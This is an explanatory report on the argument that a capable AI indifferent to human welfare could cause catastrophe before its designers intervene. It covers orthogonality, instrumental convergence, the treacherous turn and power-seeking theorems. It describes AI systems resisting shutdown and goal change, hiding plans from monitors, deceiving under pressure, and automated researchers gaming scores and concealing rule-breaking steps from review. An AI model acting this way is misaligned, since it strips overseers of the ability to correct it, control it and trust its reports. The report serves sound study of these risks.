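# Would a capable AI indifferent to human welfare cause a catastrophe before its designers could intervene?

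## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since the 2000s that an AI could destroy humanity without being hostile to it. They argue that it would be enough for the AI to be very capable, have goals that ignore human welfare, and be able to carry out powerful plans in the physical world. Most versions of the argument add that the AI would act too quickly for its designers to intervene. The best-known early statement is a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the case for the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have disputed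 nearly every step of the argument, often arguing that such an AI would be too slow, too narrow or under human control.

An indifferent AI has goals that give no weight to human welfare, for or against. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People matter to its plans only as material, tools or obstacles. Indifference is narrower than misalignment, which means having goals that differ from those the designers intended. An AI that cares about people, but too much about their safety and too little about their freedom, is misaligned without being indifferent.

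The argument is about an indifferent AI, but people tend to take it as a claim about a malicious one. Yudkowsky attributes this to the habit of picturing every mind as a human one, and he cites an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996). Their subjects heard stories about "Uncomp", a computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they slipped into treating Uncomp as humanlike, though less strongly than other subjects did with God in matching stories.

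In this argument, capability means the power to get things done by thinking, and it includes more than book learning. Yudkowsky complains that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a starving professor with a high IQ, when persuasion, strategy and social skill also "reside in the brain, not the liver". A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including these.

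Yudkowsky uses "goal" to mean the region of possible futures toward which a system steers, so a system can have a goal without feeling anything. He gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. Defenders of the argument rely heavily on this reasoning when they claim to know where a superintelligence's plan would end without claiming to know the plan. The same kind of claim is reasonable for a strong chess player, whose victory is easier to predict than any of the moves. But the claim about superintelligence is hard to test, because a defender can respond to a flaw in any one scenario by saying that a cleverer mind would find another way.

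Catastrophe here means that most or all of humanity dies or permanently loses control. Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older term "existential catastrophe", which is broader because it also includes events that destroy part of the long-run potential of intelligent life from Earth. Intervention means anything the designers or others do to stop a harmful plan in time, such as shutting the system down, cutting off its access to equipment or changing its goals.

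### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky and the writers who followed him mostly argue in prose, by example and analogy. Laid out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI can exist that is superintelligent, or near it, and indifferent to people.
2. Such an AI would have reason to take resources or power, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them.
3. Its taking them would be fatal to people, or would leave them permanently without control.
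4. It would have the physical means to do this.
5. It would get past the point of no return before its designers could stop it.

The conclusion is conditional. If someone builds such an AI, catastrophe follows, but the premises don't establish that anyone will build one. To forecast a catastrophe, a defender needs a stronger claim than premise 1, that the methods developers use would probably produce an indifferent AI. Much of the dispute is about whether this step from "can" to "probably would" is justified.

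People who find the argument obvious often skip premise 2, which is supposed to explain why the AI would be motivated to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the giant cheesecake fallacy, after the inference that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The inference leaves out any reason the superintelligence would want to bake them. One of his examples is a crude version of the argument for doom, on which nobody should build a powerful enough AI because it could overcome all human resistance and wipe out humanity. He thinks that conclusion needs a separate account of motive.

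The standard example for premise 4 is molecular nanotechnology, meaning proposed machines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Any other route from computation to large physical effects would also support the premise, if it existed and the AI had access to it.

Premise 5 is about timing, and its requirement is easier to see as an inequality. The original texts make this point in words, so the notation is this report's own.

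execution time < time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

Execution time runs from the AI's first step in a harmful plan to the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. That moment may come long before anyone dies. The right-hand side is the response time, which is how long people need to notice the plan, agree on what to do and do it, counting from the same first step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan takes 60 days. If people notice it after 10 days, argue for 5 and need 15 to shut everything down, they finish on day 30 and the plan fails. If the AI hides the same plan for 50 days, the same response finishes on day 70 and the plan succeeds. So a slow plan can succeed if it is well hidden, and an automatic monitor that cuts the power within seconds can stop a quick one. If nobody ever notices the plan, or nobody can stop the AI, execution time hardly matters.

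The usual objections dispute different premises. One is that the AI would need too long to cause a catastrophe, because physical plans require experiments, factories and deliveries, and thinking faster doesn't speed those up much. Another is that the AI would lack the broad ability assumed in premise 1. A system might be superb at chemistry and software and still be unable to run a long plan that involves laboratories, money and people.

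"Under human control" is less precise, because people use it for at least three claims. They may mean that designers will give the AI decent goals, in which case nobody will build the indifferent AI that premise 1 describes. They may mean that designers will keep it away from laboratories, bank accounts and networks, which would deny it the means in premise 4. Or they may mean that someone will monitor the AI and be ready to switch it off, which would shorten the response time. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. For example, showing that a company can switch off its model in a second doesn't show that the company would notice a reason to. Other critics dispute motive or lethality, saying that an AI might have no use for power, or that it could get what it wanted without harming people.

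### From a book chapter to a book

The oldest part of the argument is a proposal I. J. Good made in 1965. As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Good expected that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, then find further improvements and quickly far surpass human intelligence. He called this an intelligence explosion. Such an explosion could produce the AI described in premise 1, and do so suddenly. Good's proposal alone doesn't imply that the resulting AI would be safe or unsafe.

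Yudkowsky's chapter combined that idea with indifference to human welfare. The draft is dated 31 August 2006, and the chapter came out two years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky reported finding no major existing works on the subject to cite. He expected the disaster to come by mistake. He reasoned that few people would knowingly press a button that would destroy the world, but that people might well press one they confidently believed did something else.

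Yudkowsky's main illustration is a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted to build machines whose most basic emotion was love for all humans. They would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and treat it as their reward. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence trained on smiling faces might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. While the system was weak, the best way for it to get its reward would be to please real people, so its designers would see nothing wrong. He compares this to a story, which he admits may not be true, about an army neural network that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones when its makers thought it was finding tanks among trees. Hibbard replied that the comparison doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general.

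The smile example contains a version of the timing premise. Yudkowsky writes that the programmers are stronger than the system during development because they control the electricity, are cleverer than it is, and can rewrite its code without its permission. He argues that once the system becomes stronger than they are, it would resist correction and probably win. The chapter also sketches a plan that would give an AI nanotechnology in about a week, using proteins ordered through the mail.

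Later writers relied mostly on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the motive premise. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He wrote that these tendencies "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open how hard it would be to counteract them.

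In his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom gave two parts of the argument the names they still have. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts on its own goals once it is strong enough to succeed. In the inequality, this lengthens the time to detect, because good behaviour in testing is no longer evidence of good goals.

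Yudkowsky's writing grew more pessimistic over these years. In the 2006 draft he had criticised people who declared a safe superintelligence impossible, and he thought it more likely that the problem could be solved but that nobody would solve it in time. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", published in June 2022, he asked readers to take orthogonality and instrumental convergence as given. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly the whole range of things human minds can do.) Most of that essay explains why he expected attempts to solve the problem to fail. A central reason is that designers would have to succeed on their first try with a dangerously capable system, because a failure would kill the people who might have learned from it.

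*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The reference to present techniques matters because it changes the "can" of premise 1 to "would". Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the current way of making AI gives its makers too little control over what the finished system pursues, not that every possible superintelligence would kill people. Much of the book uses parables, and one of its three parts is a story about an AI named Sable. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the book's companion website, discusses the physical means. It concedes that a scientist in 1850 would have had a very hard time guessing most of the next century's inventions, but adds that scientists have foreseen some inventions decades or centuries ahead.

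### Which premise do you deny?

In March 2016 Yudkowsky gave four statements to Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who didn't share his worry, and asked which ones he denied. In summary, the first was that intelligence can serve any goal and AIs are "not automatically nice". The second was that even an AI with no hatred of people would want their atoms, more resources and control. The third was that AIs may gain capability very rapidly or end up far ahead of people. The fourth was that the first three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem.

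Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, though he found the rest of that statement too full of jargon to judge. He answered the statement about atoms and control with one word, "Agree". But he rejected rapid capability gain, and thought his colleague Robin Hanson had won that argument in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), an exchange that MIRI published. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's ability.) He also complained that claiming only a "possibility" of rapid gain commits nobody to anything, and asked for a probability with a date attached.

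He also objected that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is automatically nice. The argument requires the stronger claim that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because he thought governments would build such AIs on purpose, and those scared him no more than un-nice governments already did.

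Caplan is right that the weaker statement doesn't support the conclusion. It leaves the same gap between "can" and "probably would", which he noticed nine years before the book tried to close it. But a commenter on the post named John pointed out a weakness in Caplan's own position. If almost any goal gives an AI reason to take control of resources, as Caplan had just agreed, then dangerous AIs should be easy to make by accident, even without an ill-meaning government. To keep his view, Caplan would need to argue that this reason is usually too weak to act on, or that AIs won't be capable enough for it to matter. His doubts about rapid gain suggest the latter.

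Yudkowsky conceded in the comments that only probabilities matter, then declined to name a year for the arrival of AGI. When asked to infer his expectations from his own conduct, he said he seemed to be planning for between 8 and 40 years. He did make one testable prediction, saying he would be "pretty shocked" if ordinary life were still going on two years after an AI passed an unrestricted one-hour test of every human ability that conversation can reveal.

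Both men were discussing how fast an AI becomes capable, whereas the timing premise concerns how fast a capable AI carries out a plan. An AI that took thirty years to reach superintelligence might still execute a plan in a month. But slow progress helps the designers respond faster, by giving them weaker systems to study and time to build monitors and off-switches. So someone who agrees with Hanson has a reason to doubt premise 5 but hasn't yet refuted it.

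Another commenter, mjgeddes, gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements a 50 per cent chance, multiplied, and got about 6 per cent. Multiplying is valid only if each figure is the chance that a statement is true given that the earlier ones are. Done that way, it is a useful check for both sides. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of the five premises above, taking the earlier ones as true, should be only 59 per cent sure of all five. That figure excludes any catastrophe that AI might cause in another way.

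## Could a highly capable AI be indifferent to people?

According to premise 1, an AI could be superintelligent, or nearly so, and give no weight to human welfare. Many people's first reaction is that such an intelligent AI would recognize that human welfare matters. Defenders of the argument reply with the orthogonality thesis.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so nearly every pairing of the two is possible in principle. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not good judgement about which ends are worth having. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

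Armstrong admits in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and an agent couldn't function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe. Armstrong, who was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defends a narrower claim. Highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, so long as the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Indifference to people easily meets both conditions. Leaving human welfare out of a goal is simpler than describing it well enough to include it, and Bostrom thought an AI that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

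### Why would goals be independent of intelligence?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone who believes their building is on fire heads for the door only because they also want not to burn. If Hume was right, an AI could learn everything about human suffering and have no motive to prevent it.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom offers three arguments that don't depend on it. Even if certain beliefs motivate by themselves, an AI might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might be extremely good at planning without forming those beliefs. Or it might have nothing much like human beliefs or desires.

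Another argument is closer to engineering. In the textbook picture of a rational agent, the agent predicts what each available action would lead to, scores the possible results, and takes the action with the best expected score:

choose the action a that maximises Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does a, and the utility function U(o) is the outcome's score. The sum is over all possible outcomes. The agent uses its knowledge and intelligence to estimate P and search through the actions. U defines the goal, and a programmer can replace it without changing the rest.

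Suppose a factory AI can choose plan A, which makes 1,000 paperclips and kills 10 people, or plan B, which makes 900 and kills nobody. If its utility function U counts only paperclips, with no penalty for deaths, the AI is indifferent to people. A scores 1,000 and B scores 900, so it picks A. If U also subtracts 100 for each death, A scores 0 and B still scores 900, so it picks B. The AI makes the same predictions in both cases, including that A would kill 10 people.

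Armstrong points out that the thesis is trivially true of AIs with this design, but that many AIs have a different one. A neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has no separate U that a programmer could replace. For these harder cases, he argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient system could have, however anyone tried to produce it. No training could instil the goal, and a society that badly wanted such a system would fail even with a million years to work on it. He finds this incredible, and it is hard to disagree when the goal is as simple as counting sand. He also argues that a human society could itself pursue any goal if it had a strong enough motive. This argument is weaker, because people who counted sand for a reward would have the reward as their goal.

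In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) finds something close to a replaceable goal in present-day training. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for its behaviour, and training adjusts it to earn more. The designers choose the rule that assigns the reward, and they can train a system to excel at earning reward under almost any rule. Dung cites game-playing systems that learned to move endlessly in circles, a very effective way to collect points that was unrelated to playing the game. But he leaves open whether only some reward rules could train a system to handle the full range of real-world tasks. If so, high ability would put some limits on a system's goals.

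### Would it recognise that it was doing wrong?

Moral reasoning is a kind of reasoning, so an AI that reasons better than people about everything should reason better about ethics too. Dung discusses a stronger version of this argument from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that the abilities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may have a common root, so that nobody could easily remove one without damaging the other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as part of his evidence. He is describing what to expect by default and doesn't claim that an amoral superintelligence is impossible.

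Historical examples are weak evidence on this question, because everyone in them had a human brain and a human upbringing. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong's list of examples runs from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber.

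*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a biological argument against the thesis. It holds that an absolute separation of intelligence from values is unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to think that intelligence needs values of some kind in order to develop, but it doesn't show that those values would be friendly to people. A crocodile's learning also depends on its needs, and that doesn't make it friendly.

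In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three reasons a clever AI might treat people well: doing so serves its goals, it has a lasting benevolent disposition, or it values human welfare for its own sake. They judge each reason insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately work for it. The first is particularly unreliable because, as Armstrong notes, the AI would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its goals.

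Dung himself replies that knowing what is right differs from caring about it. He grants that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and correctly answer any question about what it ought to do. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, this knowledge would give it no motive to behave differently.

Some philosophers would deny that a highly capable AI could know what is right without caring about it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three claims they would need to be true: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). Häggström, a mathematician, calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but concedes that most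 of his defence of the AI-risk argument fails if it is true. Even then, people might not be safe. If pleasure were the only thing of objective value, a superintelligence that acted morally might turn human brains into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

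Dung also argues that internalism offers little protection even if it is true. Philosophers have long discussed the amoralist, who can explain perfectly well why cruelty is wrong but isn't moved by its wrongness at all. Internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that an amoralist doesn't sincerely judge cruelty to be wrong, because being moved is part of what makes a moral judgement sincere. So if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, an internalist could conclude only that its moral judgement wasn't sincere.

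This works against internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. It has less force against Immanuel Kant's view that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Bostrom replies to views like Kant's that an AI could be a superb planner and still lack whatever further faculty moral understanding requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Kant's view would have to hold for every possible planner to rule out an indifferent one, and nobody has shown that it does.

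### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for planning ability but still think the argument for catastrophe fails. They reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They find the first plausible only for general intelligence, meaning the broad ability people have but at a much higher level, and the second only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" means different things in the two premises.

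Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Believers in the argument expect such a system to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. But to work out that being turned off would stop it winning, the system must be able to step back from the game and consider the wider situation. People who can do that can also ask whether the game is worth winning, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides to lose. Müller and Cannon see no reason why the system would consider its wider situation without also questioning its own goals.

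Häggström answers that the system could reflect on its goal and would nearly always keep it. An AI that makes paperclips would use its present goal to judge whether preserving ecosystems is a better one. It would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually the one it already has. He allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises it a huge number of paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. The Go program can likewise consider whether killing everyone would be bad. It would conclude that it isn't if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", and if the word means something else, it can agree that killing everyone is bad and carry on.

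This argument is partly circular, as Häggström admits. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why the AI couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, paperclips had never been its real final goal. That reply makes the claim true by definition, and it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. People seem to revise theirs quite often. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may instead be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which people don't revise. He adds that AIs may differ from people in this respect.

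A trained AI might also have no single goal to protect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss the possibility that its behaviour would come from many competing habits set off by different situations. They think such a system could still plan and respond to incentives. Häggström's reason for expecting goals to stay fixed would apply to it less well, so it might revise its goals as people do. But it wouldn't necessarily come to care about people, especially if training hadn't given it any concern for them.

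Müller and Cannon grant that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps on a catastrophic scale. Their remaining doubt is whether a pure planner could be broad enough to escape human control, which concerns the AI's abilities more than its goals.

### From possible to likely

None of this makes an indifferent AI likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility, and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be easy in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a similarly modest reading, that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare. To predict that an AI will be indifferent, defenders of the thesis also need to explain how ordinary training goes wrong, and they usually give two explanations.

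Reward misspecification occurs when designers reward a stand-in for what they want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an agent rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. In another of Thorstad's cases, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Collecting keys for their own sake did little harm in training, because the agent needed keys to open chests. When the researchers put it in a world with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

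Thorstad, who mainly disputes the claim that AIs would seek power, expects some of both problems but doubts that they would be severe enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. A catastrophe would require an AI that gave far too little weight to people losing control, with complete indifference as the extreme case, or that valued something else enough to outweigh the loss. Thorstad says that no known example of misgeneralisation is close to being as severe as the argument requires, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

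Thorstad also draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stress that language models already understand morality and what people mean by their instructions well. Much of the older worry was about designers who had to write a goal as a crude formula. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave every living person tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked about infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

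Dung's distinction between knowing and caring applies here too. GPT-4o's answer is evidence that the model can tell what people want, but a con artist can also do that without caring about them. A conversation can't show which goals a system has, because an indifferent system that needed its questioner's approval would give the same answer.

But people can also rely too heavily on this reply. The tomato agent had no concept of a healthy garden for its trainers to reinforce, whereas a language model has a fairly good concept of human welfare. That removes one cause of misspecification, the difficulty of reducing human wishes to a formula. Yudkowsky also defines a goal by where a system steers, whatever it feels. By that definition, a model that steers away from harming people in a wide range of situations has their welfare among its goals to some degree. It is harder to know whether it would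 keep doing so in situations very unlike its training, including ones where it no longer needed anyone's approval.

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives another reason to doubt that AIs will have alien goals. The most capable systems learn from human writing, and even their bad behaviour has been recognisably human. Yudkowsky and Soares cite "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became jealous after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier replies that jealousy is a human emotion, and that developers have since made such overt hostility extremely rare. She agrees with the book, though, that the methods they used may not work on far more capable systems.

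### Evidence from trained models

Current models sometimes have correct information but act contrary to it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can already measure. One is deception, which the paper defines as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. Another is sycophancy, or giving up the truth to agree with a user.

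Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow set of examples can also make it misbehave on a broad range of other questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the damage as broad but uneven. They varied the training schedule for one narrow task and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could partly predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after the narrow training from its internal activity on the test questions beforehand. The training also shifted this activity in similar directions for the training examples and the test questions.

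These results suggest that a model's good behaviour can be less secure than it looks, and that developers could accidentally damage it. They are far from showing that a model is indifferent to people. A model that answers some questions badly and others well may still give weight to people's welfare, and bad answers are weak evidence of a stable goal.

Chen and colleagues moved models in the opposite direction by having AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, search for training methods that would reduce one kind of misbehaviour at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general ability.

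The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In almost every case, the best methods reduced the misbehaviour in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke it. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. That comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

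The small models in the main experiment had at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But the team also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored close to the released version on the same ten failures.

Both studies suggest that a modest amount of training can make a model's conduct considerably better or worse. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the training changed the model's conduct while largely preserving its abilities, roughly as the orthogonality thesis would predict. But the results also suggest that developers have a good deal of influence over how their models behave, at least for current systems.

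It is much less clear that this influence would extend to a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure, and they contrast these with tasks where flawed human judgement could let an AI's errors pass unnoticed. Even for measurable failures, training against a single benchmark didn't improve performance on others. None of the ten benchmark suites measures whether an AI would still give weight to people once it no longer needed them, and a model that hid its goals might pass all ten.

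The team also detected cheating by the automated researchers in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, which it excluded from the results. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark. A few hid a step that broke the rules so that their method would pass review. The monitors could read the agents' code and check it against a fixed list of rules, which is much easier than judging the goals of a system that is smarter than its judges.

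## Why would an indifferent AI seek power over people?

Indifference to human welfare gives an AI no reason to protect or harm people. Defenders of the argument say the motive for seeking power comes from instrumental convergence, the idea behind premise 2 that an AI would have reason to take resources and power whatever its ultimate goals.

### The same means to different ends

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He predicted that, unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He expected the same of any sufficiently powerful system that chooses its actions to reach a goal, however it was built.

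Self-preservation is the simplest case. The robot can't play chess once someone has switched it off, so it has reason to prevent that even if it has no fear of death. Bostrom limits this argument to goals that extend some way into the future. He also notes that a program can copy itself, so it might have no reason to protect any particular copy as long as something went on pursuing its goal.

Bostrom thinks that preserving its goal is more fundamental to such a program than preserving itself. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. This is a disaster by the standard of its original goal, so the agent has reason to guard against the arsonist, and equally against a well-meaning programmer who would change its goal. Both writers allow exceptions. An AI might delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will probably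 never matter. Bostrom adds that it might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, if nobody would otherwise make deals with it. That exception could help people considerably, but only while the AI needed their cooperation and they could really check its goals.

Resources are useful for almost any goal. Omohundro lists space, time, matter and free energy, and a chess robot could use all of them to play more and better chess. A person who wants more land usually cares at least a little about who already lives there, but the chess robot wouldn't, because its goal doesn't refer to anyone else.

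An AI has reason to improve itself because a better algorithm helps with every later decision. Omohundro expects it to do this carefully, since a botched change might alter its goals. He doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement by locking the AI out of its own code or giving it a revulsion to changing itself. He thinks the AI would look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building a second program to do what it couldn't.

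Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that the AI might struggle to resist. He compares the tendencies to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to file, but most people do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

Omohundro gives good reasons to think that more resources would help an AI, but he says little about how much it would risk to get them. People file tax returns because the burden is small and the alternative is worse. Similarly, whether a chess robot should steal a second computer depends on how much better it would play and what would happen if someone caught it.

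### A theorem about keeping options open

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an AI that turned the planet, people included, into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. Sceptics reply that such stories project human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question with a proof. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing an action in each, and receives a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

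Suppose an agent is at a fork. One action shuts it down, which puts it in a state it can never leave. The other lets it continue to any of three further states, A, B or C, and stay there. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so all that matters is where it ends up. Draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have no chance of happening. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and

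P(continuing is optimal) = P(the highest reward is at A, B or C) = 3/4

If there were 99 further states instead of three, the agent would avoid shutdown with probability 99/100. It usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is only one of several states it could end up in, even though nobody has given it a fear of death or a love of power.

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four different numbers, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. The 10 falls on shutdown in only 6 of them, so continuing is optimal in the other 18, or 3/4. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most of these reassignments. Their theorem guarantees only that at least as many reassignments favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one, so the 3/4 in this example doesn't hold in general.

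They define an agent's power in a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well it could do from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't control it, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, one that can choose between two permanent states has 2/3, and one that can choose among three has 3/4.

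These results assume that the number of states is finite, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy. Relabelling some states must also make the smaller set of options part of the larger one. The result about shutdown further requires that the agent maximize its long-run average reward. "Most" gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, although designers don't choose among them at random.

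Within those limits the result is quite general. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards make it better not to die immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture, and do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

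Later work relaxed the assumption of optimality. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two further theorems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) covered a broad class of decision-makers that could be redirected from one objective to another, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that an agent with a learned goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* points out that Turner and Tadepalli's result still concerns tendencies across many possible goals and can't establish what any particular agent will do. Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. If he is right, a theorem about which actions earn the most reward is an uncertain guide to what a trained neural network will do.

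### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence slide between three claims of very different strength:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
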